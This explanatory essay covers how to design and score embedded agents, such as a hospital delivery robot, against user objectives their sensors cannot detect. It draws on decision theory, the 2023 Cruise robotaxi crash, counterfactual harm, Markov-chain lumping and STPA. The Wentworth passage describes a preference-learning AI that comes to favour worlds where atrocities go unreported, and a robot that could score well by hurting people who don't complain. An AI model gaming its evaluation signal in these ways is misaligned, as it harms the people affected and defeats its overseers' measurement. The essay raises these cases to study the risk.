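# Designing and validating embedded agents against user objectives they cannot sense

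## What does it mean to judge an agent from outside?

An embedded agent is a controller that runs inside an environment, repeatedly reading it through sensors and acting on it. Examples range from a thermostat to a robot that carries supplies around a building. Engineers tend to evaluate such a machine by what it can measure, such as its speed or its distance from the nearest obstacle. The people who live with it care whether anyone was harmed and whether the supplies arrived, and its sensors cannot detect some of this. Judging an agent from outside means scoring it by what happened in the world, including what its sensors missed.

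Schoppers and Shapiro (1998), in *Designing embedded agents to optimize end-user objectives*, turned this gap into the design problem of finding the controller that best meets an objective stated in the user's terms, even where the controller cannot sense what those terms describe.

A hypothetical hospital robot delivers medicines and linen to the wards. It has a range sensor, which measures the distance to surrounding objects, and wheel sensors, which measure its own motion, but nothing that detects injury. When it rounds a corner at visiting time, its edge catches a visitor's ankle and the visitor hops back in pain. The range sensor measures a short distance, then a longer one. It could produce the same readings if the visitor had seen the robot coming and stepped aside. These events are very different for the hospital, but the robot's software cannot tell them apart.

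### Sensors, percepts, actions and states

A sensor turns a physical quantity into a signal, but the raw signal is seldom much use for making decisions. Software has to turn it into a percept, the combined output of the sensors and recognition software at one moment, such as "obstacle ahead, about an arm's length away". *An Intelligent Robot for Helping Astronauts* (Erickson, Grimm and Pendleton, 1994) describes these steps in a NASA prototype for retrieving tools or astronauts that had drifted away from a spacecraft. A laser scanner and stereo cameras supplied images. Software found the object of interest in them, estimated its orientation repeatedly, and used those estimates to work out how it was turning. The arm's controller then used the orientation and rotation estimates to plan a grasp.

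Percepts of this kind contain errors. The NASA team ran 500 simulated trials for each test object, turning the object at random each time. With up to 3 percent noise in the distance readings, most estimates of the object's orientation were within 5 degrees of the truth. The team could measure these errors because it knew the true orientation from the simulator, whereas the robot's software had only the images.

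An action is anything the agent does to the world. A control rule determines which action the agent takes, given its current and remembered percepts. The hospital robot's rule might be to slow down when something comes near, stop when it comes very near, and otherwise keep going.

The state of the world is the whole situation at a moment, including things no sensor registers, such as the visitor's bruised ankle. Nobody can write all of that down, so a modeller works with a short list of coarse states: "corridor clear", "person close by", "robot stuck", "someone hurt". Each coarse state covers a class of situations that the observer treats as the same for evaluation.

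Even when the control rule is fixed, much of what happens next depends on chance, such as whether a visitor appears or a lift stalls. The standard model for this is a Markov chain, which lists the possible states and, for each one, the probability of moving to each of the others or staying put at the next step. Those probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the system reached it. The control rule affects some of them. If the robot slows earlier at corners, the step from "person close by" to "someone hurt" becomes less likely, but visitors enter the corridor as often as before. Over a long run, the share of time the chain spends in each state settles, under mild conditions, to a fixed value.

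Utility is a number representing how good or bad the observer considers a coarse state. The time-averaged objective is the long-run average utility per unit of time, calculated by multiplying each state's utility by its share of time and adding up the products. The robot's percepts do not appear in that sum. They affect it only through the behaviour they make possible, which changes the shares of time.

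### The problem Schoppers and Shapiro set

Schoppers and Shapiro presented their paper in July 1997 at a workshop on agent theories, architectures and languages in Providence, Rhode Island. They begin with a mismatch of vocabulary. A control algorithm can distinguish only the states that its artificial perception system can tell apart, but end users want to evaluate performance in terms such as "safety, opportunity, and throughput". They call this a "user acceptance issue", which places the problem with the person who has to decide whether to adopt the machine. A hospital that wants to know whether a robot is safe for patients learns little from a correct proof that the robot always brakes when the range reading falls below a threshold, because the proof is only about sensor readings.

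They study "discrete-state stochastic control systems", meaning systems that move partly by chance between separate, listable states. They cite the chapter on Markov chains in David Luenberger's textbook *Introduction to Dynamic Systems*. The objective is a time average, and they derive a gradient from it that a designer can use to improve the agent in rounds.

NASA paid for part of the work, and Schoppers and Shapiro already knew the agency's robots. *The astronaut and the banana peel* (Shapiro, 1989), a conference paper very probably by the same Daniel Shapiro, had described a rescue scenario for the astronaut retriever early in that project. Schoppers had later designed control software for the robot, also with NASA money.

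That earlier design contrasts with the 1997 paper. *A Software Architecture for Hard Real-Time Execution of Automatically Synthesized Plans* (Schoppers, 1994) proposed that planning software keep writing small control programs, which a second system would run with guaranteed timing. Each program had to meet a control engineering standard called closed-loop stability, which meant bringing the controlled system into a set of goal states in finite time and, in the absence of disturbances, keeping it there. Schoppers adds that if enough sensors malfunction, the robot will not see new hazards approaching and so "cannot be held responsible for avoiding them".

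An external objective counts a robot's collision with an astronaut in full, even if the robot's sensors had failed. The robot may not deserve blame, but an evaluation that excuses the collision leaves out what a crew member would most want to know, which is how often people come to harm with this robot around. The designer has to look for the remedy in the design, perhaps in spare sensors or a lower speed. The 1994 architecture already had remedies of this sort, including a top speed that would fall when computers or sensors failed, but it had no score in the crew's own terms to show how much each remedy was worth.

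In the title of the 1997 paper, "embedded" means situated in an environment and acting on it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the word in a stronger sense, for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

### Utility outside the agent

The idea that the score belongs to someone other than the agent has a clean precedent. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, defined agents and environments separately and then placed utility outside both. An environment, in their scheme, has a transition function $f_e$, which gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a perceptual filter $f_p$, which gives the percept from the current state:

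$$X(t+1) = f_e(A(t), X(t)), \qquad O(t) = f_p(X(t)).$$

Here $X(t)$ is the state at time $t$, $A(t)$ the action and $O(t)$ the percept. The agent function $f$ takes the percepts received so far, written $O^t$, and returns an action, $A(t) = f(O^t)$. Agent $f$ and environment $E$ together generate one history of states, $\text{effects}(f, E)$. Utility $U$ assigns a real number to that whole history, and the number is the value of the agent:

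$$V(f, E) = U(\text{effects}(f, E)).$$

The key difference in these definitions is that the agent function takes percepts as input and the utility function takes states. Russell and Subramanian call utility "external to the agent and its environment" and say that it defines the problem the designer has to solve. Some agents may contain an explicit copy of the utility function, but the theory does not require one.

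Let $x$ be a state in which the visitor is hurt and $x'$ one in which the visitor is fine, with the hospital robot receiving the same percept in both, so that $f_p(x) = f_p(x')$. If the earlier percepts also match, the agent function must return the same action in both cases, so no control rule can make the robot call a nurse in $x$ and drive on in $x'$. The utility function can still assign the two histories arbitrarily different values. Memory helps only if the earlier percepts differ, for example because the wheels registered a jolt a moment before.

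Scoring the robot on injuries is still useful because the designer is choosing between whole agent functions, which differ in how often they lead to histories that include an injury. A robot that moves slowly round blind corners will hurt fewer people than one that takes them at full speed, although neither ever detects an injury. Russell and Subramanian define the best agent as the best among functions of percepts, so an agent can meet their definition without responding to anything it could not perceive.

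Their own worked example, an automatic mail sorter, fits this pattern. It scans the address on a letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. The aim is to sort accurately, reject few letters and avoid jams. The sorting program decides from the scanned image and, in one version, a signal that time is up. The score depends on the state of the receiving bins, but the program can score well without seeing them.

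Russell and Subramanian were mainly concerned with time. No real program can compute the ideal action in a complicated environment before the next percept arrives, so they looked for the program with the highest value among those a given machine can run. They called this property bounded optimality. Schoppers and Shapiro worked on the limits of perception instead. Slow hardware and poor sensors both reduce the set of agents a designer can build, but neither is a reason to change $U$.

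A designer rarely knows which environment the agent will meet. Russell and Subramanian therefore average $V$ over a set of possible environments, each weighted by its probability, so that a design isn't judged good on the basis of one quiet week on an empty ward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) goes further, defining performance as expected return (accumulated reward) averaged over the environment's dynamics, the starting state, the true reward and the policy, or control rule, that the designer ends up with. This average measures the design process rather than the particular agent it produced.

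### Objective, reward and behaviour

Talk of "the robot's goal" conflates three things that can differ. The external objective is the observer's score, which for the hospital covers deliveries made and injuries avoided. An agent-held objective is a reward or goal function that the agent computes from its percepts and actions. It might give points for reaching the ward and a penalty whenever the range reading drops too low. Behaviour is what the robot does in the corridor.

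The word "utility" adds to the confusion. *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2025), a review of agent modelling, uses it for an agent's level of "happiness", which is internal to the agent. The standard textbook account uses a different term, "performance measure", for a score on sequences of environment states. *Towards Self-constructive Artificial Intelligence* (2019) summarizes that account and repeats its advice to design the measure "according to what one actually wants in the environment".

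An agent can be scored from outside even if it has no objective of its own. A hospital robot that follows braking rules computes no reward, but the hospital can still judge it by counting injuries. When an agent does have an objective, its behaviour may fall short of it. Russell and Subramanian describe a chess program that searches every line to the end of the game, which would choose perfect moves but lose by running out of time.

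A controller can also follow its own rule exactly and fail the people around it. In *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, Thomas Erickson recalls an energy management system in an Apple building that switched the lights off after a set interval at hours when nobody should have been around. One Saturday evening it switched them off while a father and his six-year-old daughter were there, and the girl wanted to know who had turned out the lights. The system had worked by the standard of its rule, which concerned the hour and the lights.

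The designer could give the external score to the agent. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) considers a designer who holds the goal while a separate learning agent pursues it, and allows the designer to observe more than the agent does. One arrangement it describes is to feed the rewards to the agent as a separate input. This works only if a person or instrument can produce the reward. The hospital could do this for deliveries, since a nurse can sign for each one. For injuries, it would depend on reports that come late or never, and a robot that receives no report cannot tell whether a visitor was unharmed or had a bruise that nobody reported. The alternative is to give the agent an objective it can measure that stands in for the user's, an approach Shapiro later pursued with Schachter in *User-agent value alignment* (2002).

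## Why would a user care about outcomes the robot cannot sense?

The hospital robot has a range sensor because it has to steer. An engineer choosing its sensors considers what the controller needs to get down a corridor without hitting things, what each sensor costs, and whether anyone sells one that works. A range sensor does well on all three. The robot has no sensor for bruises because nobody sells one and it would not help the robot steer.

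The hospital cares about outcomes the robot cannot sense because its patients are frail, its nurses need clean linen by seven, and its staff had duties to patients before the robot arrived. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, argue that those duties still apply when a machine takes over the work. Under what they call the Partnership Principle, people may hand a task to an autonomous robot only if they reasonably believe that it will not violate their own obligations in carrying it out. They don't think this holds in every case. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps someone's toe has arguably not violated its owner's obligations, but an autonomous car that runs over the same person's foot may well have. The stakes on a ward are closer to the car's, and a nurse's duty not to injure patients still covers injuries the robot cannot detect.

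So one list, of sensors, comes from the needs of control and the parts catalogue, and the other, of concerns, comes from the user's life. Nothing makes them coincide. They do overlap in places: throughput, one of the terms in which Schoppers and Shapiro expect users to judge, is something a delivery robot can count for itself. Where the lists differ, there are four quite different reasons:

- No sensor registers the fact.
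- The sensor data contain the fact, but the software misreads them.
- The effect comes later, or in another place.
- The outcome is not a physical state at all, because it depends on a norm or on what would otherwise have happened.

### Missing sensors and misread data

The example of the visitor's ankle involves a missing sensor, but a machine can also have the right kind of sensor with its view blocked. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that a self-driving car's own body blocks its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, close to the car and underneath it. The lidar therefore cannot detect someone lying there, when their position matters most.

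Misread data are harder to guard against because a list of the machine's sensors does not reveal the problem. The accident Koopman analyses is the best-documented example.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi crossed an intersection in San Francisco alongside a human-driven Nissan. A woman was in the far crosswalk, against the signal. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi began to brake only a quarter of a second before it reached her, so it had slowed by at most half a mile per hour. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped with her underneath.

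Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to work out what the software had done, and later filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The software had correctly registered a collision. To choose a response, it also needed the location of the impact, which it inferred from the objects it had been tracking just beforehand. At that moment the lidars had a clear view only of the woman's raised leg, which was bent out toward the neighbouring lane. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact.

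The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed put after a frontal impact, but its rule for a side impact was to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge mislabelled, so the software rejected the spot as a stopping place. The car set off again less than a tenth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped because her body resisted the motion and caused a mismatch in the rotation of its wheels, which the software handled as a degraded state of the vehicle. The woman was injured but survived, according to Carrier Management (2024).

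A camera on the car's left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault.

The software went wrong by misjudging where the woman was. Exponent does not blame its failure to recognise her as a person. After a collision, the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so a firm classification would have changed nothing. The control rule prescribed pulling over for the percept "side impact", so an engineer who checked the car's actions against its own percepts would have found that it followed the rule correctly.

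Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the federal safety regulator, covers 950 units of the driving software. According to the report, the defect could recur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The remedy was a software update that, by Cruise's account, would have kept the car stationary.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to, even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. But Exponent also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in the lane, would have prevented the impact, and Koopman relies on that figure. No controller reacts instantly, so I would rely more on Koopman's other point, about anticipation.

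Almost two seconds before the Nissan struck the woman, the software had them on paths consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might hit each other.

### Effects that come later or elsewhere

Suppose the hospital robot carries linen from a ward with a stomach infection, and a week later two patients on another floor fall ill. The robot's readings were always accurate, its software interpreted them correctly, and the deliveries arrived on time. It could not have detected the harm while it was acting, because the patients had not yet fallen ill.

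Distance, like delay, can put an outcome beyond what a robot can sense. Koopman recounts that before the October accident, Cruise's cars had already strained relations with San Francisco by interfering with emergency responders and clogging public roads. A robotaxi that stops in its lane because it cannot resolve a situation may have done the safest thing, judging by its own sensors, but it cannot see the ambulance stuck four cars back or the patient waiting for that ambulance.

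Koopman suggests that these two sorts of unsensed outcome may have conflicted. He writes that one can imagine criticism of stranded robotaxis encouraging design decisions that favoured getting out of the way quickly after a collision. This is conjecture, but the recall report describes the post-collision manoeuvre as a way to minimise both safety risks and "other disruption". If he is right, a designer trying to avoid disruption for people down the road, whom the car could not sense, made the outcome worse for a person under the car, who appeared in the sensor data but was not recognised.

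### Harm as a comparison

The hospital robot drives past a man who has slipped and is sitting on the floor. If the hospital bought it only to move linen, most people would say that it failed to help him, not that it harmed him. If the hospital had told staff that the robot would raise the alarm for anyone on the floor, and they had cut back their rounds as a result, driving past him would look more like harm. The corridor, the man and the robot's path are the same in both cases. Hutler and colleagues treat this as a design question, because whoever builds a robot to "do no harm" has to define its sphere of responsibility and decide how far allowing a harm counts as causing one.

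Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) try to make that sort of judgement precise in *Counterfactual harm*. They start from a standard philosophical account under which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it.

 They compare what happened with what would have happened under some default action, and count only the shortfall. For a finite list of possible outcomes, the harm done by action $a$ in context $x$ with outcome $y$ is

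$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

Here $\bar a$ is the default action, $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that would have followed it, and $U$ is the affected person's utility. The probability is conditional on the actual outcome, which serves as evidence about the alternative one. The maximum discards cases in which the default would have turned out worse. A matching formula for benefit counts those cases, and an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus that of the default.

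Their medical example shows what the formula adds. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. The following figures use no treatment as the default and assign 1 to survival and 0 to death.

| | Survive | Would have died, but survive | Would have survived, but die |
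|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | – | – |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

The last column is the expected harm. Someone who looks only at survival has no reason to prefer either treatment, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer the first. A clinical trial alone cannot determine the expected harm. It would show 50 percent survival without treatment and 80 percent with it, which is compatible with any harm from 0 to 20 percent. Narrowing that range requires a causal model of how the treatment works.

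Richens and colleagues then prove a result about factual objectives, their term for objectives that score an action by the context, the action and the actual outcome, but not by what would otherwise have happened. For any such objective, some change in how outcomes depend on actions makes it "strictly harmful", meaning that at least one policy that is optimal by the objective sometimes takes an action when another was available with less expected harm and at least as much expected utility. Retraining the agent under the new conditions does not help.

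In the two-treatment example, suppose a designer notices the problem and adds a penalty for deaths after treatment 2, so that the agent prescribes treatment 1. Now suppose the treatments swap mechanisms, so that treatment 1 is the one that kills. Survival is still 80 percent for both and the agent's data are the same as before, so it keeps prescribing treatment 1.

The theorem assumes that there are at least three actions, counting the default, and that the person's utility depends on outcomes, meaning that for any two of these actions, the best outcome under one is better than the worst outcome under the other. It therefore doesn't cover a patient who would rather die treated than live untreated. It also assumes a single agent making a single decision, with no hidden common causes of action and outcome.

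These conditions are mild, but the conclusion is weaker than it may sound. It guarantees that a bad shift exists for each objective, but doesn't establish how likely that shift is or how much harm it brings. It also counts ties, which matters because an agent that already maximises the patient's own utility can be strictly harmful only by picking the worse of two equally good options, because nothing beats the maximum.

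These outcomes can still matter a great deal in practice. Richens and colleagues applied their definition of harm to a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, fitted to trial data. A dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 percent and the treatment effect by only 2 percent.

### Is "injured" good enough?

The time-averaged objective depends on how long people spend injured, but not on whether they would have been injured anyway. The theorem covers single decisions and does not automatically extend to a long-run average, but the average has the same limitation.

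In many settings the blind spot is small, and a short calculation shows when. Let $p$ be the probability that someone suffers an injury on a given trip with the robot, and $p_0$ the probability for the same corridor and the same few minutes without it. Take the robot's absence as the default. The harm, $h$, is the probability of an injury that would not have happened otherwise. At most $p_0$ of the injuries would have happened anyway, so

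$$p-p_0\;\le\;h\;\le\;p.$$

Counting injuries therefore overstates the harm by no more than $p_0$. If there are 20 injuries per 100,000 trips with the robot and 1 without it, the harm is between 19 and 20 injuries per 100,000 trips, and the hospital can treat "injured" as a state with almost no loss of accuracy. But if a robot steadies frail patients as they walk, and they fall on 3 percent of walks without it and 2.5 percent with it, the robot may have caused none of the remaining falls or all of them. The count would be the same whether the robot prevents a few falls or prevents many and causes nearly as many new ones.

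The Cruise accident shows another weakness. The Nissan had already hit the woman when the robotaxi reached her, so a yes-or-no state "injured" would not change while the robotaxi dragged her along the road. An observer could fix this by using grades of severity, which is part of choosing coarse states.

The choice of default takes more thought. The pull-over harmed her if the default is a car that stays still, which is the comparison implicit in the recall report. Cruise's managers spent the first night pressing a different comparison, in which the Nissan's driver never hits her. That comparison is fair for judging what the Nissan's driver did, but it does not help evaluate the pull-over. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for picking the default. They leave the choice to whoever asks the question and regard that freedom as an advantage.

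Their account also has well-known trouble with harms that pre-empt other harms. If the hospital robot knocks a visitor down a second before a runaway trolley would have done so, the visitor is no worse off than without the robot, and the plain formula gives zero harm. Most people would still say that the robot harmed the visitor. Richens and colleagues answer with a version that follows only selected causal paths. It holds fixed that the trolley hit nobody, and so compares the fall with no fall. This gives the intuitive answer, but the evaluator must also choose which paths to follow.

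Some philosophers avoid the comparison by defining harm as causing a bad state, such as pain, disease or death. Richens and colleagues object that "causing" brings the comparison back in, and that a thief who takes half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, even though the winner is still rich. The first objection matters wherever patients are likely to suffer a bad outcome if the robot does nothing. The second hardly matters in a hospital corridor, because the outcomes people worry about there are bad by anyone's standard.

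### Things that exist only in the user's model

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes a difficulty more fundamental than the limits of any particular sensor. People mostly value things they infer from their sense impressions, such as whether other people are happy, rather than the impressions themselves. In statistical terms, these things are latent variables, which are quantities in a person's model of the world that the person never observes directly. People also care about the true values of these variables, not their own estimates of them. For example, someone whose friend vanished ten years ago may hope that the friend is living happily, even though they may never find out.

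Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank those worlds. The person ranks a world low if its pictures include mass graves on the news, but doesn't notice a massacre that went unreported and ranks that world as usual. The AI ends up favouring worlds in which mass killings stay out of the news. A hospital that scored its robot only by incident reports would face a milder version of the same risk, since a design could score better by hurting people who don't complain.

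The person's values depend on differences that pictures do not capture, such as whether an apparent smile is a grimace, so more pictures would not be enough to learn those values. Observing people's choices has a similar limit, because choices reflect people's estimates and give no information about things those choices never affect.

Worse, a latent variable may correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. Similarly, an early nineteenth-century hospital might have wanted a robot to keep patients away from miasma, the bad air that doctors then blamed for disease. A robot with a modern model of infection has no variable for miasma. If it adopts the hospital's model, it will make poor predictions about who falls ill. If it keeps its own, the instruction has no definite meaning, and somebody has to decide whether the hospital wanted ventilation,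 clean hands or the absence of a smell. Wentworth uses the term "pointers problem" for the general task of finding what, if anything, such variables correspond to.

Users of a delivery robot will rarely care about outcomes that only they can understand. Doctors and engineers can both identify injuries, delays and infections, and a present-day language model can usually tell what a nurse means by "frightened". It is harder to detect whether a particular patient is frightened now, and harder still to build a controller that acts on it. Schoppers and Shapiro's approach avoids part of the problem because the score is in the observer's terms, which the agent need not share. Somebody must still be able to check whether those terms apply, which may not be possible for "patients feel looked after" if two nurses on the same ward would apply it differently.

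### Why not just add sensors?

Adding a sensor is often the right answer when a robot cannot detect an outcome the user cares about. If a hospital cares about collisions with ankles, it can fit a pressure-sensitive bumper so that the robot can stop and call a nurse. No control rule could make the robot do this when the two situations produced identical readings. Adding a sensor works whenever a suitable device exists at a tolerable price. It does not work for pain, which no device on a passing robot measures, though a bumper reading is a useful clue to it. Sensors can also have drawbacks besides their price. Cameras on a ward, for example, would record patients who have not agreed to it.

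Extra sensors help less when the software misreads the data it already has. The robotaxi had a camera with the woman's legs in view, wheel sensors that registered the resistance from her body, and a record of a pedestrian a few feet away moments earlier. "Sensors and fast reactions only present the possibility of safety", as Koopman puts it, and safety also depends on classification and tracking. A camera under the car might have supplied evidence too clear to misread, but it would also have given the software more data to interpret. Cruise's remedy was to change the software, without adding a sensor.

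Koopman's recommendation is easier to implement than either. He wants the car to wait briefly for a remote operator after any collision, and to stay still until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone under the vehicle. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear the scene, but by then the car was already pulling over. A controller that stays still when its percepts are doubtful can do well on an outcome it never senses.

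If an effect occurs later or elsewhere, the hospital can measure it where it occurs. Infection records from the other ward might eventually show a link with the linen round. They arrive a week after the robot needed them, so they can improve next month's cleaning schedule but come too late to change the delivery that caused the harm. Someone also has to establish that the linen was responsible, because patients catch infections in many ways.

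No sensor can measure what would have happened without the robot. A camera can record that a patient fell while holding the robot's arm, but not whether the patient would have fallen when walking alone. Better data can improve a causal model, and comparing wards with and without the robot would give both injury rates, which put limits on the harm, though those limits can be wide, as the walking robot shows. The man sitting on the corridor floor presents a different problem. A good camera would let the robot detect him, but the hospital would still have to decide whether stopping for him is part of the robot's job.

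## How are the observer's coarse states and utilities set?

A hospital that wants to score its delivery robot first has to decide which situations to treat as the same state. It can then assign each state a number for how good or bad it is.

### Which situations count as one

The observer's coarse states partition the set of situations, so every situation falls into exactly one state. A navigation engineer distinguishes a robot carrying linen past the pharmacy from one carrying it past the chapel, but a hospital that only wants the linen delivered can count both as "delivering". *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who wants one to three fruits in a container, so apples in a basket or pears in a carry-bag would both be acceptable.

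A handful of classes is enough for evaluation. Let $\pi(s)$ be the long-run share of time spent in situation $s$, and $u(s)$ its utility. If every situation in class $C_k$ has the same utility $u_k$, the time-averaged objective $J$ is

$$J=\sum_s \pi(s)\,u(s)=\sum_k u_k\sum_{s\in C_k}\pi(s).$$

The inner sum is the total share of time spent in class $k$. The observer needs only that total, even if the class contains millions of arrangements of people, doors and trolleys. Suppose a log of 10,000 minutes has 9,000 spent delivering, 995 spent waiting and 5 with someone hurt, and the hospital values each minute of these kinds at 1, 0 and −100 respectively. The score is (9,000 − 500)/10,000, or 0.85 per minute.

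A partition is too coarse if the observer prefers one situation to another in the same class. For the Cruise accident, in which a woman was knocked down and then dragged, a single class "injured" would be too coarse because it would not distinguish being knocked down from also being dragged.

The robot also groups situations by the percepts they produce, and one of its groups may span more than one of the observer's. In this table, the rows are percepts and the columns are the hospital's classes.

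| | Nobody hurt | Someone hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Range reading drops, then rises | A visitor stepped aside | The robot's edge caught a visitor's ankle |
| Range reading stays short | A trolley is parked in the way | A visitor has fallen in front of the robot |

The robot can tell the rows apart, but the hospital cares about the columns. Finer percepts of the same kind, such as range readings to the nearest millimetre, would add rows but might not separate the columns. Baldassarre and colleagues formalise this mismatch by giving the user and the robot separate observation functions, which turn the same states of the world into different observations. They define the user's utility function on the user's side.

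### When a coarse model still predicts

The formula for $J$ scores time already spent. A designer also has to predict how changing the robot would alter the share of time spent in each class. That requires a model of what leads to what, and classes that are fine for scoring may be too coarse for prediction.

If an observer merges states of a Markov chain and records only the class, the next step may depend on earlier classes as well as the present one. A chain is lumpable with respect to a partition if the merged process is still a Markov chain. Alves, Saporito and Carvalho (2024), in *On the lumpability of tree-valued Markov chains*, give the standard test. Let $q(x,C_k)$ be the probability that the next step from state $x$ leads to some member of class $C_k$. Whenever $x$ and $y$ belong to the same class, the test requires, for every class $C_k$,

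$$q(x,C_k)=q(y,C_k).$$

In words, all members of a class must have the same chance of moving to each class.

A model that physicists use to study how gases settle passes the test. It has $N$ numbered balls in two urns, and each step moves a randomly chosen ball to the other urn. There are $2^N$ arrangements, but an observer who records only the number of balls in the left urn still sees a Markov chain. If that urn holds $m$ balls, the chance that it loses one at the next step is $m/N$, whichever balls they are. Chakraborty (2026) states the general condition in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*: "the partition must respect the dynamics".

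Grouping states by the answer to an observer's question often does not preserve the Markov property. *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes that merging states typically disrupts this property. Alves and colleagues studied random processes that move between possible evolutionary trees. With seven species there are 10,395 trees but only 11 shapes, and merging trees of the same shape preserves the Markov property exactly. But biologists usually want to know whether a particular group of species forms its own branch, and merging trees by the answer to that question does not, in general, leave a Markov chain.

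The hospital robot can go wrong in the same way. Suppose it starts to wait after 10 percent of its delivering minutes. In 90 percent of waits, someone is crossing the corridor, and the robot moves on with probability 0.9 in each following minute. In the other 10 percent, a lift has stalled, and that probability is 0.1. The hospital values both kinds of wait at 0, so they can be merged into one state for scoring. But a robot that has just begun to wait has an 82 percent chance of moving on in the next minute, while one that has already waited five minutes is almost certainly facing a stalled lift and has a 10 percent chance. The merged state doesn't record how long the robot has waited, so it can't distinguish these two situations.

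This problem can go unnoticed for a long time. With these numbers, people account for half of the robot's waiting minutes and lifts for the other half, so an engineer who uses the log to estimate a single probability of moving on will get 0.5. A single-state model with that probability correctly predicts that the robot spends one sixth of its time waiting. Suppose the designer then reroutes the robot through a service corridor where nobody walks, so that only stalled lifts delay it. The model now predicts that the robot will wait 2 percent of the time, but the true figure is 9 percent. The prediction is wrong because 0.5 was an average over both kinds of wait, and the new route removes one of them.

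The fix is to split waiting into two states in the model and give both a utility of 0. Utilities can stay coarse while the model of state transitions becomes as fine as the dynamics require. Bisimulation, a stricter condition for agents that choose among actions, also requires more than equal reward. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) explains that two states are equivalent under bisimulation only if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and the same probabilities of reaching each class of equivalent states next.

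Exact agreement is rare in practice, but a designer can often accept a small difference. Alves and colleagues define the lumping error as the difference between two members of a class in their probability of moving to a given class. For the two kinds of wait it is 0.8, which is far too large to treat them as one state. If a person crossing and a porter with a trolley led to probabilities of 0.90 and 0.88, the error would be only 0.02, and few designers would separate them.

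### Starting from losses

The hospital still needs a list of classes. Safety engineers have a method for drawing one up, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which begins with the losses that people refuse to accept. In the first step, as John Thomas describes it in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), the analyst identifies the stakeholders, asks what each one values, and turns each value into a loss. For the delivery robot, patients and visitors value their safety, so injury to a person is a loss. Nurses value a stocked ward, so a missing delivery is another. Managers might add damage to equipment and the disclosure of patient information.

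Thomas warns against naming components or causes in a loss. This keeps the list of losses in the stakeholders' terms. "A visitor is injured" belongs on the list whether or not a sensor failed, but "range sensor failure" does not. Losses may also involve parts of the environment the designer does not control. Thomas advises writing down any losses the analysis deliberately leaves out.

STPA distinguishes losses from hazards. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. A nuclear plant's release of radioactive material is a hazard, and whether it kills anyone depends partly on the wind, which engineers can't control. For the robot, a hazard might be moving fast with a person within reach. The hospital need not assign a utility to that state, since no one has been hurt yet, but a model that omits it will predict injuries poorly. Losses are therefore a natural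 source of the observer's classes, and hazards can guide how those classes are divided further in the model.

Thomas suggests grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, because reviewers find it harder to spot what is missing from a long list. He also tells analysts not to use the word "unsafe" when describing a hazard, since the description should define what unsafe means. The same advice applies to an observer's states, because two reviewers could score the same afternoon differently if a state is described as "the robot behaves dangerously".

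SAE, the engineering standards organisation, has since turned STPA into a standard, J3307, whose intended uses include healthcare safety research. However, STPA lists only outcomes to avoid. It includes useful work only as something that can fail, a "loss of mission", so an observer who wants to reward deliveries has to add that state separately. Stakeholders can also rank their losses, but STPA does not measure how much worse one loss is than another.

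Military engineers use a standard with built-in grades. The US Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E places the possible result of a hazard in one of four severity categories. These are its thresholds for injury and money, leaving aside its separate ones for environmental damage:

| Category | Injury or illness | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
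| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | At least one lost work day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost work day | Under $100,000 |

The standard dates from 2012, and *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a Department of the Air Force safety supplement, still refers to it. Grades like these would capture some of the difference between being knocked down and being dragged. A hospital could not copy them unchanged, because lost work days mean little for a patient already in bed. Extra days in hospital would be a better measure.

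The categories are also too broad for each to have a single utility. The catastrophic category includes one death, ten deaths, and a $10 million loss in which nobody is hurt. This causes few problems when the categories are used to decide which hazards need attention first, but an observer who assigned one utility to the whole category would be treating those outcomes as equally bad.

### Three labels for a robot's run

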